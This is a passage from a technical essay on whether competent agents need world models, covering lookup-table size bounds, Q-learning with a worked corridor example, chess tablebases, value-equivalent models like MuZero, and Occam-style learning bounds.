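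If all 2N entries are different, the shortest table divides the budget equally. Each codeword then uses 1/(2N) of it and has a length of log₂(2N) bits. The whole table therefore takes at least

2N log₂(2N) bits

For example, four pairs have eight entries, which need three bits each, or 24 bits in total. If some entries repeat, the table can be shorter, because the program can give common entries shorter codewords. An entry that makes up a fraction p of the table gets log₂(1/p) bits, so the minimum length for N pairs is 2N times the entropy of the entries.

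Harwood's example is a program that adds a thousand zeros to the end of any string. A program that does this directly stays the same length however many strings it is tested on, but a table needs a new row for each. Suppose the program being tested is one million bits long. The minimum size of a table passes one million bits at about 31,400 pairs, so if the program answers correctly for that many inputs, with all inputs and outputs different, it cannot be a pure table. At that point, each further pair adds about 35 bits to the minimum.

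For a program of a trillion bits, the number of correct answers needed rises to about 14 billion. Applying the bound to a neural network also requires knowing how many bits its parameters can store, which has to be determined by experiment.

### Objections to the bound

One objection to Harwood's formula is that a table doesn't have to store its inputs. For addition modulo 113, the formula gives a minimum of about 287,000 bits, but a table of the answers alone needs only 87,000. A 100,000-bit program that gave every answer correctly would therefore fall below the bound, and it could still be a table in the ordinary sense.

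A commenter on the post raised a more general version of this objection. A program could use a hash function, which converts any input into a row number, and never store the input. The commenter suggested that counting distinct outputs would give a more robust bound. Harwood said he had assumed a table would return an error for any input it did not contain. He agreed that the number of distinct outputs limits any attempt to exclude lookup from every part of a program.

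This matters for agents because their outputs are actions, and there may be only a few. With five actions, a program could have a five-row table and a function that sends each situation to the correct row, but then the function would be making all the choices. If the function is general-purpose and equally suited to any task, the table needs a separate entry for each situation. When the actions are equally common and follow no pattern, each entry takes at least 2.3 bits, so a million bits can hold about 430,000 entries. A tester would need nearly fourteen times as many correct answers as Harwood's figure of 31,400 to rule out this kind of table.

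Another objection is that many programs both compute and look up, like the one that squares a number's last digit. Harwood replies that the first step, taking the remainder, merges many inputs, so they don't each have a separate row. The program as a whole is not a lookup table, and he thinks it should pass the test because the first step reflects something real about the function. Levesque's Book B passes for the same reason.

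The same discussion included a program that tries every possible output and checks whether each is correct. Harwood argued that the program must already have computed an answer in order to check it. The commenter replied that one can check whether a number solves an equation without knowing how to solve it. The commenter is right, and the example shows that knowing a program isn't a lookup table reveals little about how it works. Harwood himself describes the bound as a very weak selection theorem.

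### Keeping only short policies

Researchers who work on the agent-like structure problem hope to prove something stronger by capping description length. They propose running every policy in a wide range of environments and keeping only those that perform well and can be described in at most n bits. A table with an entry for every possible history grows exponentially with the number of steps, so it eventually exceeds any fixed cap. With two possible observations per step and one-bit actions, a table covering 39 steps exceeds a cap of a trillion bits.

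The proposal gives each policy a score between 0 and 1 for how agent-like its structure is. As a working hypothesis, an agent-like structure consists of a world model, a planner that uses it and a representation of what the agent values. The hoped-for theorem says that every policy that survives the filter has a score of at least

1 − ε(t, δ, n)

Here t is how long the policies run, δ is how far they may fall short of ideal performance, and ε is an error that should approach zero as t grows and δ shrinks. The cap must be at least as long as the shortest true agent, or it would exclude the agents too. The proposal does not define the structure score, so for now it is a plan for a theorem rather than a precise conjecture.

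### A short program need not be a model

A maze-solving rule shows what a length cap can miss. A robot can always reach the exit of a maze with no loops, however large, by following the left wall. At each step it turns left if it can, otherwise goes straight, otherwise turns right, and otherwise turns back. It travels each corridor at most once in each direction, so it eventually finds the exit.

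The rule doesn't predict anything or keep a record of where the robot has been, and it can be written as a lookup table. The robot senses whether there is an opening to the left, ahead or to the right, which makes eight possible readings. Each row lists one of four moves for one reading, so the table takes 16 bits. A length cap that excludes every full table of histories would therefore still allow this table of current observations, which solves infinitely many mazes.

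An agent that can't store a full lookup table doesn't necessarily need a world model, because a short rule can ignore most details of a situation. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) overlook this possibility in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*. They consider a person who must decide each day whether to walk or take the bus. They argue that a table with an entry for every combination of weather, bus delays and goals would be infeasible, so the person's decision rule must encode how each action changes the outcome and must therefore contain, in effect, an internal world model. They are right that the full table is infeasible, but the person could instead follow the rule "take the bus if the pavement is wet", which covers a huge number of situations and doesn't encode what would happen on a walk.

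Adlam and colleagues' argument is stronger for unfamiliar situations and new goals, where a system with only stored answers has to guess from similar cases. The maze rule can also fail harder tests. In a maze with loops, the robot may circle forever. If speed counts, it does badly when the exit is ten steps straight ahead and there is a long dead end to the left. It also fails if someone asks it to stop at a particular junction, because the rule doesn't take a goal into account.

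Requiring an agent to achieve a wide range of goals and capping the length of its policy's description would exclude both the maze rule and the full table, and would also strengthen the informational claim. If a successful agent's policy has a short description, combining that description with the procedure Richens and colleagues use to recover transition probabilities gives a short description of how the environment works. In this sense, the agent must have compressed its world. It still doesn't follow that the agent reconstructs those probabilities when it acts.

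### Does compression favour search?

Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave a reason to expect short programs to use something like a model. Some tasks need a policy too complex to store case by case, and training tends to favour simpler solutions. A program that searches for good actions can be a very compact form of such a policy, because it needs only a search procedure and a way to judge the results, and works out the details when it runs. Their examples include chess and Go, which have enormous numbers of positions but can be played using the same general method of searching through possible moves. Such a search has to work out where each move leads, so if compression favours it, compression also favours a world model.

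The argument assumes that training favours short descriptions strongly enough to matter, which is far from obvious for a network with plenty of spare capacity. It also assumes that the world is regular enough for a model to be compact. In the randomly generated worlds that Harwood and colleagues studied, the table of best actions is much shorter than a description of the world. Even in a regular world, the argument requires search to be shorter than every other method that works. In mazes without loops, the left-wall rule is shorter, because it needs 16 bits while a search program needs a map and a planner.

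Finally, the argument covers the length of the program but not its running time. A program that plays perfect chess by searching every possible continuation is short, but it would never finish choosing its first move. Unlike a limit on length, a limit on running time therefore favours working out answers in advance and storing them.

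## Reinforcement learning that reaches optimal play from a table

Nobody could build Block's conversation machine or Levesque's Book A, but some real tables produce optimal behaviour. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, a method called Q-learning fills in such a table from experience. Researchers call a method model-based if it estimates the environment's transition probabilities and rewards and uses the estimates to plan. Q-learning is model-free because it learns the value of each action directly.

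### How Q-learning fills in its table

The table has a row for each state and a column for each action. Each entry, called a Q-value, estimates the total reward the agent will collect if it takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards. Later rewards count for less. A reward s steps away is multiplied by γˢ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 called the discount factor. When the agent takes action a in state x, receives reward r and arrives in state y, it changes a single entry:

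Q(x, a) ← (1 − α) Q(x, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(y, b) ]

The term max_b Q(y, b) is the largest entry in the row for y. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far the updated entry moves towards the new estimate. After the update, the agent can discard the experience. To act well, it looks up the row for its current state and takes the action with the largest entry.

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table's entries converge to the optimal values with probability 1. Their theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, and an agent that sees the state. The chances of each next state must depend only on the current state and action. The table must also have a separate entry for each pair of state and action, since Watkins had found that other representations may fail to converge. The learning rates for each entry must have an infinite sum,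 while their squares have a finite sum, as with 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Such rates are large enough in total to correct any starting value, and they shrink fast enough to average out random variation. The infinite sum requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often.

Watkins and Dayan do use a model in their proof. They imagine writing each experience on a card, and they use the deck to define an artificial environment that replays old experiences at random. The agent's table is always exactly optimal for this environment, whose transition probabilities approach the real ones as the deck grows. But the deck exists only in the proof, and the agent stores only the table. Watkins and Dayan point out that if the agent did store its experiences and replay them endlessly, it would in effect be estimating a model and planning with it.

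Q-learning weakens the reply that a good table must have been filled in by something that already understood the task. The learner fills in the table through trial and error in the environment, without predicting the next state. Its Q-values predict only total reward.

### A corridor worked by hand

Take a corridor with three cells, A, B and C, and an exit to the right of C. The agent can move left or right, and moving left from A leaves it in A. Leaving through the exit pays 1 and ends the run, and all other moves pay 0. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 1/2, and start with zeros everywhere. (A constant α breaks the theorem's condition on squares, but nothing in this corridor is random, so there is no chance variation to average out.)

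Suppose the agent walks right from A to the exit on each of its first three runs. On the first run, only the entry for moving right from C changes, to half of 1. On the second run, the entry for moving right from B becomes ½ × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225. The effect of the reward spreads back by one cell per run. If the agent goes on trying both actions in every cell, the entries approach the values in the last two columns:

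| Cell | Right, after run 1 | Right, after run 2 | Right, after run 3 | Right, final | Left, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.101 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| B | 0 | 0.225 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 1 | 0.81 |

The larger final entry in each row is for moving right, which is optimal.

A corridor with different dynamics can have the same final table. In the original, moving left from C always leads to B, whose best entry is 0.9, so the move is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Suppose instead that moving left from C takes the agent to A with probability 10/19 and leaves it in C with probability 9/19. The average value of the next cell is (10 × 0.81 + 9 × 1)/19, which is still 0.9. Every entry stays the same, so nobody could tell from the table which corridor the agent had learned in.

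If the rewards are known, each Q-value determines only one average of the values of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities (a model trained only to predict value has the same ambiguity). In a world with 10,000 states, each entry gives one equation for 10,000 unknown probabilities. A table for a different reward would give another equation, which is why much more about the probabilities can be recovered in theorems about agents with many goals.

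### Too little memory for a model

With 10,000 states and 4 actions, the value table holds 40,000 numbers. A full transition model needs a probability for every combination of state, action and next state, or 10,000 × 4 × 10,000 = 400 million numbers. At four bytes per number, the table takes 160 kilobytes and the model 1.6 gigabytes. An agent that has finished learning could keep just the best action for each state, which takes 2.5 kilobytes at two bits per action.

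Theorists use this difference to define model-free algorithms. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) follows the convention that an algorithm is model-free if it uses substantially less memory than the full model would take, however much data it has seen. When such an algorithm learns to act optimally in an arbitrary environment, it cannot have stored a complete model of that environment, because it lacks the memory.

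This argument works only for worlds with no simple structure. If each action in each state had only one possible outcome, a model could store just the next state for each state and action. That would take 40,000 entries of about 13.3 bits each, or 66 kilobytes, which is less than the value table.

### What happens when the task changes

Watkins and Dayan concede that requiring the agent to try every action in every state infinitely many times may be a strong condition, but they argue that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker one when outcomes are random. The agent also doesn't generalize between similar states, so the table entries for a state it has never visited keep their starting values.

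Even a finished table is specific to one task. Suppose the corridor's exit no longer gives a reward, and pushing against the left wall from A now gives a reward of 1. An agent starts in B with the old table, always takes the action with the largest entry, and keeps learning at the same rate. It first walks out of the exit and receives no reward. On its next run, it moves back and forth for 13 steps and pushes the wall on the fourteenth, although it could have done so on the second. An agent that had a model of the corridor's transitions and was told the new rewards could recalculate every value before taking a step.

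A change in the dynamics also makes a model out of date, but only in the rows for the transitions that changed. If a door closes in a large building, a model needs new entries for the few moves through that door, while the value table needs new entries for every room whose best route went through it.

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studies an agent that explores without seeing rewards and must afterwards act nearly optimally for whatever rewards it is given. The number of runs it needs grows in proportion to S²A, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions, and a lower bound shows that this is close to the best possible. For a single task, Chen and colleagues give bounds that grow only with SA. Preparing for every reward therefore adds a factor of S, just as storing a full model does.

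A model can help an agent even if the agent doesn't face every possible task. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) compared learners on 15 combinations of grid map and task, where the reward depended on completing several stages in order. Model-based learners consistently needed far fewer steps than Q-learning. Sharing one model of the map across the stages made learning roughly ten times faster than relearning the map for each stage.

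### How much experience a model saves on one task

Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, studied a learner that plays repeated runs of H steps, T steps in all. They measured regret as the total reward lost during learning compared with optimal play. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bounds for long learning periods are:

| Method | Regret | Numbers stored |
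|---|---|---|
| Best model-based methods | √(H²SAT) | S²AH |
| Q-learning with exploration bonuses | √(H³SAT) | SAH |
| Lower limit for any method | √(H²SAT) | – |

The storage figures include a factor of H because the dynamics may differ at each step of a run. On this measure, going without a model makes the result worse by only a factor of √H, or 10 for runs of 100 steps, regardless of the number of states.

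The exploration bonus is essential because it raises the estimated value of actions the agent has seldom tried, which leads the agent to try them. The common alternative is to take the action that looks best most of the time and a random one occasionally. If all table entries start at zero, an agent that explores this way can lose reward on the order of A^(H/2) before it succeeds, which is about a million for two actions and 40 steps.

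The gap is also small only after a very long learning period. The full bound for Q-learning has a second term, √(H⁹S³A³), which is larger than the first until T reaches about H⁶S²A². With runs of 10 steps, 100 states and 4 actions, that is about 160 billion steps. Jin and colleagues don't know whether the term reflects a real limitation of Q-learning or only a weakness in their proof.

Later work removed the factor of √H. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a model-free algorithm, UCB-Advantage, that matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. But Chen and colleagues report that such guarantees still apply only after an extremely long initial period, whereas model-based methods are optimal for any amount of data. It is not yet known whether a model-free method can do the same while still using less memory.

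Chen and colleagues discuss a proof that plain Q-learning can need about 1/(1 − γ) times as much data as the best model-based method, even with a simulator that lets it try any action in any state. For γ = 0.99 this is a factor of 100, and it can occur in a world with only four states and two actions. A common explanation is that the update rule takes the largest of several noisy estimates, which tends to be too high. The disadvantage disappears when there is only one action, because the rule then has only one estimate to use.

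These results show that using a model reduces the experience a learner needs, but the model doesn't have to be accurate. The best model-based methods need an amount of data that grows with SA, while the model has S²A entries. In a large world, a learner can therefore plan nearly optimally for one task with a model whose entries are mostly poor estimates.

### Worlds where a table is hopeless

The gap can become exponential when there are too many states to list. *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) constructs worlds whose state consists of many variables, each depending on just one variable at the previous step. With 20 variables that take four values each, there are about 1.1 trillion states, but 320 numbers describe how all the variables change for a given step and action. The paper proves that a model-based learner needs a number of runs that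 grows only polynomially with H, while a model-free learner needs on the order of 2^H. With far fewer runs, the model-free learner has at least a one-in-three chance of losing more than half of the maximum reward in at least one of these worlds.

Sun and colleagues define a "model-free" learner as one that never sees the state, only the scores that a fixed set of candidate value functions or policies assign to it. This loses no information if the candidates include every possible table, so the theorem doesn't contradict the results for tabular Q-learning. The comparison also gives the model-based learner a set of models that includes the true one, while the model-free learner gets only the optimal value functions and policies for those models. They acknowledge that this is a stronger assumption, and that a richer set of candidate functions can reveal the state and remove the model-based learner's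 advantage.

Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared the complexity of the dynamics with that of the optimal policy. In their example, the state is a number between 0 and 1, written in binary. Each step deletes the first digit after the point and shifts the others forward. The agent gets a reward whenever the first digit is 1. It can also take a small penalty to add 2^(−H) to the new state, where H is the number of steps over which rewards matter. This flips a digit far back in the sequence.

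The best policy is to pay the charge whenever digit H + 1 of the current state is 0, so that a 1 reaches the front later. A graph of the dynamics has at most three straight pieces for each action, but the policy has 2^(H+1) pieces, or about two million for H = 20. Dong and colleagues proved that a policy made of straight pieces needs exponentially many of them to earn at least 92% of the optimal reward. A neural network with a fixed number of layers and a width polynomial in H therefore cannot represent a near-optimal policy.

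This is a concrete example of Hubinger and colleagues' argument that compression favours search, but it is weaker than it looks, because "check digit H + 1" is also a very short policy and involves no prediction. The theorem rules out shallow networks and tables of intervals, but not other short rules.

*Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a stronger separation, using environments built from hard logical puzzles. A small network can represent the dynamics, but finding the optimal action is NP-complete, so no fast rule can always find it unless P = NP. An agent that plans with a model doesn't have to store the answers, but it faces the same difficulty.

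Some randomly generated environments also have optimal policies far more complex than their dynamics. Dong and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments whose dynamics had at most four pieces, and 8.6% had optimal policies with more than 100 pieces. When they designed the dynamics to fluctuate more, 68.7% had optimal policies with more than 1,000 pieces. In one environment, a model-free network with 16,384 hidden units failed to find a near-optimal policy after a million runs, but adding three steps of planning with a learned model was enough to find one.

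They found no such gap in realistic simulated robot tasks, where large enough networks could represent policies that matched the best known performance. Conversely, they note that the dynamics can be far more complex than the values when the reward depends on only part of a complicated world. For example, a robot that sorts parcels by colour doesn't need to model the weather outside.

### Chess endgames played by lookup

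The largest tables in practical use for perfect play are chess tablebases, which store the outcome of every position with up to a certain number of pieces, counting the kings. revoof, in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, announced the first free set for seven pieces, by Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man. The chess site Lichess now also offers part of the eight-piece set. Lichess' *Op1* gives these figures:

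| Tablebase | Legal positions |
|---|---|
| Complete, seven pieces | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Partial, eight pieces | 5.0 × 10¹⁴ |
| Complete, eight pieces (not yet built) | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ |

Adding an eighth piece multiplies the number of positions by about 90. The partial eight-piece table covers positions where a white and a black pawn block each other's path to promotion. These are only 1.3% of eight-piece positions but about half of those that arise in real games, so a table can be far more useful than its coverage suggests.

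The partial set takes up 63 tebibytes, or about 1.1 bits per position after compression. At the same rate, the complete set for eight pieces, a quarter of the 32 that begin a game of chess, would take about 4,800 tebibytes. Lichess says it does not expect it soon. In *Tablebase suggestion*, syzygy estimates that building the largest eight-piece tables without pawns would take at least 37.2 terabytes of working memory, at one byte per position.

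Compression makes the tables smaller but slower to query. Gomboc, Shelton and colleagues, in *Comparing Lossless Compression Methods for Chess Endgame Data*, found that the widely used Syzygy format was the most compact of those they tested and also the slowest. They also tried decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of tests on the position. A tree can give one answer for a whole group of positions, so it is not strictly a lookup table.

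Chess tablebases are computed from the rules of the game, whereas Q-learning fills its table from experience. A program starts from checkmates and known wins and works backwards to find the positions from which a player can force one of them. The rules it uses are a complete and exact model of chess. A player also needs them to choose a move, because the tablebase stores values for positions rather than for moves. The player has to work out which position each legal move leads to, then look up those positions. With a table of the best move in every position, a player could win every winnable endgame the table covers without predicting anything. In principle, a two-player version of Q-learning could fill in that table from games alone, but it would have to try every legal move in hundreds of trillions of positions, most of them many times.

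## Models that predict only value

A Q-learning table stores values and doesn't predict states, while a full world model gives the probability of every possible next state. Some models fall between the two, predicting the effects of actions only well enough to get values right. An agent can plan with such a model even if many of its other predictions are wrong.

### When two models are interchangeable

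A policy's value function gives, for each state, the total discounted reward an agent will collect by following the policy from there. A planner can compute it with the Bellman operator, which takes any function v that assigns a number to each state and replaces each number with the result of looking one step ahead:

(T_π v)(x) = E[ r(x, a) + γ v(y) ]

E is the average over the actions a that policy π takes in state x and the states y that may follow. Repeating the operation converges to the policy's value function from any starting v.

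*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines two models as value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if the models' Bellman operators give the same results for every policy and function in those sets. A planner that uses only these policies and functions gets the same answers from either model.

The two versions of the three-cell corridor with identical Q-values are such a pair. Moving left from C leads to B in the first version, and to either A (with probability 10/19) or C in the second, but the cells' optimal values give an update of 0.81 in both. A function that is 1 in A and 0 elsewhere gives an update of 0 in the first and about 0.47 in the second, so adding it to the set distinguishes the two models.

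### How fast the alternatives disappear

Adding policies or functions can only shrink the class of equivalent models, and the true model always stays in it. For m independent policies and k independent functions, Grimm and colleagues proved that the number of values still free to vary is at most

|S| (|S||A| − mk)

where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. Functions are independent if none is a weighted sum of the others. Policies that each take a different action in every state are also independent.

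The formula comes from counting equations. A transition model has |S| probabilities for each state-action pair, or |S|²|A| entries in all. Applying one policy's operator to one function gives one linear equation per state, so m policies and k functions give |S|mk equations.

With 10 states and 4 actions, a transition model has 40 rows of 10 probabilities. Each row must sum to 1, so it has nine free numbers, for a total of 360. Four independent policies and five functions reduce the total to at most 10 × (40 − 20) = 200. With ten functions instead of five, the bound is zero, and only the true model remains.

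The bound is slightly loose because it ignores the requirement that each row sum to 1. With that requirement, five functions leave at most 160 numbers free and nine determine the model, unless some weighted sum of the functions is the same in every state. Variety in the policies matters just as much. If the only policy always takes the same action in a given state, nothing constrains the 30 rows for the other actions, so 270 numbers stay free however many functions we add.

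Grimm and colleagues see this freedom as an advantage for an agent with limited capacity. They trained models of restricted size on the same data, some to predict transitions as accurately as possible and others to be value equivalent. In small test worlds, planning with the value-equivalent models gave better policies, especially when the size limit was tight.

### What a planner can ignore

*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) relaxes the requirement further. A model is proper value equivalent for a set of policies if each policy has the same value function in the model as in the environment, so intermediate updates no longer have to match. The paper proves that if this holds for every deterministic policy, any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment. Many different models can meet the condition, even when the set contains every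 possible policy.

Irrelevant features are one reason that different models can support optimal planning. Suppose the ten states consist of five positions, each with a lamp on or off, and the lamp affects neither rewards nor movement. The value of any policy that ignores the lamp depends only on position. A model can then predict the correct probability of each next position but split it arbitrarily between "on" and "off", and planning is still optimal. This leaves up to five free numbers in each of the 40 rows, or up to 200 in total.

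A model can also be wrong about movement. Grimm and colleagues trained a model on a grid of four connected rooms and ran the optimal policy inside the model. The simulated agent often moved diagonally, which the real grid doesn't allow. These errors balanced out, so every policy still had the correct value in the model.

*Minimal Value-Equivalent Partial Models for Scalable and Robust Planning* (Alver and Precup, 2023) describes a squirrel that has to reach a nut while a hawk flies back and forth overhead. An optimal plan depends on the squirrel's position and the hawk's position and direction. A model used for planning can omit the clouds, the wind and the weather without reducing the squirrel's reward.

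However, the guarantee of optimal planning can fail if the set leaves out even one deterministic policy. If that policy is the only optimal one, the model may undervalue it and the planner may choose a worse one.

### How MuZero learns its model

The best-known system with a model of this kind is DeepMind's MuZero. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) describes its three connected networks. The first converts observations, such as a Go board or an Atari screen, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and an action, and outputs a reward and the next hidden state. The third estimates the value of a hidden state and assigns a probability to each action. To choose a move, MuZero searches a tree of possible action sequences, using the second network to extend them and the third network's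 values and probabilities to select which to explore.

MuZero trains its model by running it forward five steps along the actions taken in a stretch of recorded play. At each step, the training procedure compares the predicted reward with the observed one, the predicted value with an estimate based on later results, and the predicted action probabilities with those the search produced. The procedure never compares the hidden state with the real state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the transitions have no training target of their own.

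In Go, chess and shogi, MuZero matched the superhuman play of AlphaZero, an earlier program that was given the rules. It also set a new record across 57 Atari games. In Go, searching with the learned model worked as well as searching with the exact rules, even with about 100 times as much search time per move as in training. When Schrittwieser and colleagues switched the training objective to Q-learning and removed the search, the system learned Ms. Pac-Man more slowly and reached a much lower score.

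In 2021, Grimm and colleagues showed that, under simplifying assumptions, reducing MuZero's training error also reduces its error in proper value equivalence. But their result covers only the policy that generates the training data, and optimal planning is guaranteed only if the model predicts the correct values for every deterministic policy.

### Away from its own policy

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this gap matters, using 80 MuZero agents trained on three tasks: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. The models predicted rewards accurately a step or two ahead, but errors grew with the number of steps, even for the agent's own policy, and were larger for action sequences that the agent was unlikely to choose. In the first two tasks, models from early in training also gave very inaccurate value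 estimates for the better policies that the same agent learned later. This limits planning, since a search can't find a good policy that the model undervalues.

They then removed the third network's guidance, so that the search had no preference among actions and judged positions by playing random moves inside the model. The search failed completely in the landing task and in Breakout. It worked partly in the pole task, but much less well than the same search with the true dynamics. The guidance normally keeps the search close to the actions the agent would take anyway, for which the model is most accurate. He and colleagues suspect that the model helps mainly by giving MuZero a richer way to represent values and policies.

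That may be too pessimistic for board games, which they did not test. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained versions of MuZero with a decoder, an extra network that turns hidden states back into pictures. On small Go boards and in Gomoku, a game where players try to get five stones in a row, the pictures stayed accurate for several imagined moves but were blurred by the twentieth. In Atari games, small moving objects such as the ball were often blurred or missing. Larger searches kept improving play in the board games but reduced scores in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man once they reached thousands of simulations.

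The decoder's training also shaped the hidden states, so these pictures don't show that an ordinary MuZero represents the board. Guei and colleagues' comparison of different settings is more informative. In Breakout, the pictures were mostly wrong when the decoder had a low weight in training and much better when it had a high weight, but the agent's game scores showed no clear trend. Either good play didn't depend on the missing details, or the weakly trained decoder failed to find them.

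The search also continued past the end of games. In one Gomoku example, White completed five in a row after Black had already won, and the model's predicted value still favoured Black. Predicted values remained accurate for about ten moves past the end of a game, though these states correspond to no legal position.

When outcomes are random, training a model to predict value can favor a false model over a correct one. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) studies training that compares the value of a randomly sampled prediction with the value of an observed outcome. Suppose the real corridor is the one where moving left from C leads to A or C at random. A model with the correct probabilities has an average squared error of 0.018, because its samples often differ from the outcomes. A model that always predicts B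 has an error of only 0.009, so training favors the false model. The paper derives a correction for this bias. MuZero's original model has no randomness and avoids the bias, but the paper also proves that a model without randomness can be enough to predict values one step ahead in a random world. In the corridor, such a model would get the value right while predicting a cell that the agent never enters.

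### More goals, fewer possible worlds

In a maze with one goal and no randomness, the optimal value of a state depends only on its distance from the goal, so two states at the same distance have the same value. *VPFlow* (2026) uses this in a planner for reaching goals, by treating predicted states as equivalent if they have the same value for the current goal. Values for a second goal often distinguish such states. For example, two street corners that are equally far from the station are rarely the same distance from the airport.

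In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) worked out how many goals are enough for an agent's Q-values to determine the transition probabilities, given the rewards. In a finite world with random outcomes, their guarantee requires at least as many independent goals as states. This agrees with the count for ten states, where ten independent functions fully determine the probabilities.

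If the investigator knows that each action has only one possible outcome, a single goal can be enough to infer the transitions. *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions* (Adamczyk, 2025) does this by subtracting the reward from a Q-value, dividing by γ, and finding the state with the resulting value. In the corridor, moving left from C has a Q-value of 0.81 and no reward. Dividing by γ = 0.9 gives 0.9, the value of B, so the move leads to B. The random alternative fits the same Q-value, and only the assumption of a single outcome rules it out. How much an investigator can infer from narrow competence therefore depends on what they already know about the world.

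The method also requires states to have clearly different values. In the three-cell corridor, Adamczyk's bound allows errors of about 0.02. In a longer corridor, the values of neighbouring cells 50 moves from the exit differ by less than 0.0006, and the bound allows errors of only about 0.0001.

Letcher and colleagues also tested trained agents, using a procedure that adjusts a candidate model until it is consistent with the agent's Q-values. In three versions of the four-room grid with increasing randomness, they recovered the dynamics almost perfectly from 1, 4 and 20 goals respectively. For a simulated robot arm, four goals about position were enough to recover an accurate model. Policies trained entirely inside that model were close to optimal at reaching target speeds, a task the original agent was never trained on.

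Competence at enough different tasks thus determines the dynamics, though competence at just one can leave them largely undetermined, in line with what Richens and colleagues proved about policies. This is a strong reason to expect an accurate model in an agent that plans, because model errors that are harmless for one goal hurt performance on another. The same reasoning doesn't apply to an agent that doesn't plan, since a table of Q-values for every state, action and goal satisfies the same equations.

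### Does a value-equivalent model count as a world model?

MuZero has a world model in the loosest sense of the term, which is a component that the agent learns from experience and uses to simulate the results of actions. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the term this way and says that MuZero learns a world model. If a world model has to be a simulator that generates realistic observations, MuZero generally does not have one, because its training doesn't require the hidden states to contain enough information to reconstruct an observation.

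If a world model is defined as a model that predicts what the environment will do next given an action, MuZero partly qualifies. It predicts the next reward, which comes from the environment, but its next hidden state doesn't have to correspond to any real state. A model that is value equivalent for all policies and all functions fully qualifies, because only the true dynamics meet that condition.

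Li and colleagues' definition requires that a simple function can recover a simplified state of the world from the network's activity. Value equivalence doesn't guarantee this, so each trained network has to be checked separately. Guei and colleagues' decoder can't be used to check an ordinary MuZero, because it took part in the training and is not a simple function.

The structural claim fits MuZero better than it fits any table, because MuZero has a separate part that stands in for the environment and uses it to choose actions. But that part can be wrong about most transitions, so MuZero may lack information about the environment that a table can contain. A table of an optimal agent's actions for every history and goal determines the transition probabilities, even though no part of it makes predictions.

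## Occam, compression and PAC-Bayes bounds

The tables that satisfy the necessity theorems have a row for every situation and goal. A system that learns from examples never sees most of the situations it will have to handle, so a table of its training examples has gaps. According to learning theory, if a system's description is short enough compared with the amount of data the system fits, the system will probably be right about new inputs too.

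### Why stored answers don't help with new inputs

In addition modulo 113, the training data leaves out 8,939 pairs. Any answers to those pairs would be consistent with the training data, so there are 113⁸⁹³⁹ (a number with more than 18,000 digits) ways to complete the table, and only one of them is addition. Each of the 113 possible answers to an unseen pair appears in an equal share of the completions, so the training answers alone don't favour any of them.

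The no-free-lunch theorem establishes the same point for learning methods. The version in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) assumes that every way of assigning answers to inputs is equally likely. On inputs outside the training data, any learner then has the same expected error as random guessing, which is (K − 1)/K for K possible answers, or 99.1% for K = 113. The theorem applies equally to a table and to a network that has learned to add.

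To do better, a learner needs an assumption that connects seen inputs to unseen ones, and a pure table has none. A designer could add one, for example by making the table copy the answer from a neighbouring pair when a row is missing. But the assumption has to suit the task. In modular addition, changing one of the two numbers by 1 always changes the answer, so copying from that neighbour is always wrong.

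The no free lunch theorem makes the extreme assumption that the world has no regularities. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) notes that almost all long sequences have no description much shorter than themselves. If the data do have a short description, preferring short descriptions is enough to learn from them.

### A guarantee for short programs

*Occam's razor* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1987) proves a theorem that supports this preference. If a method can quickly find a nearly shortest rule consistent with any set of observations, then, given enough examples, its rule will probably be approximately correct on new ones. This is how the computer scientist Leslie Valiant defined successful learning.

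If a program gives wrong answers for more than a fraction ε of inputs, it gets one randomly drawn example right with probability below 1 − ε, and all m training examples right with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm).

There are 2ᴸ programs of L bits. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, a fact known as the union bound. The chance that some L-bit program fits all the training examples despite an error rate above ε is therefore at most

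2ᴸ e^(−εm)

Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives the Occam bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every L-bit program that fits all m examples has an error rate of at most

(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

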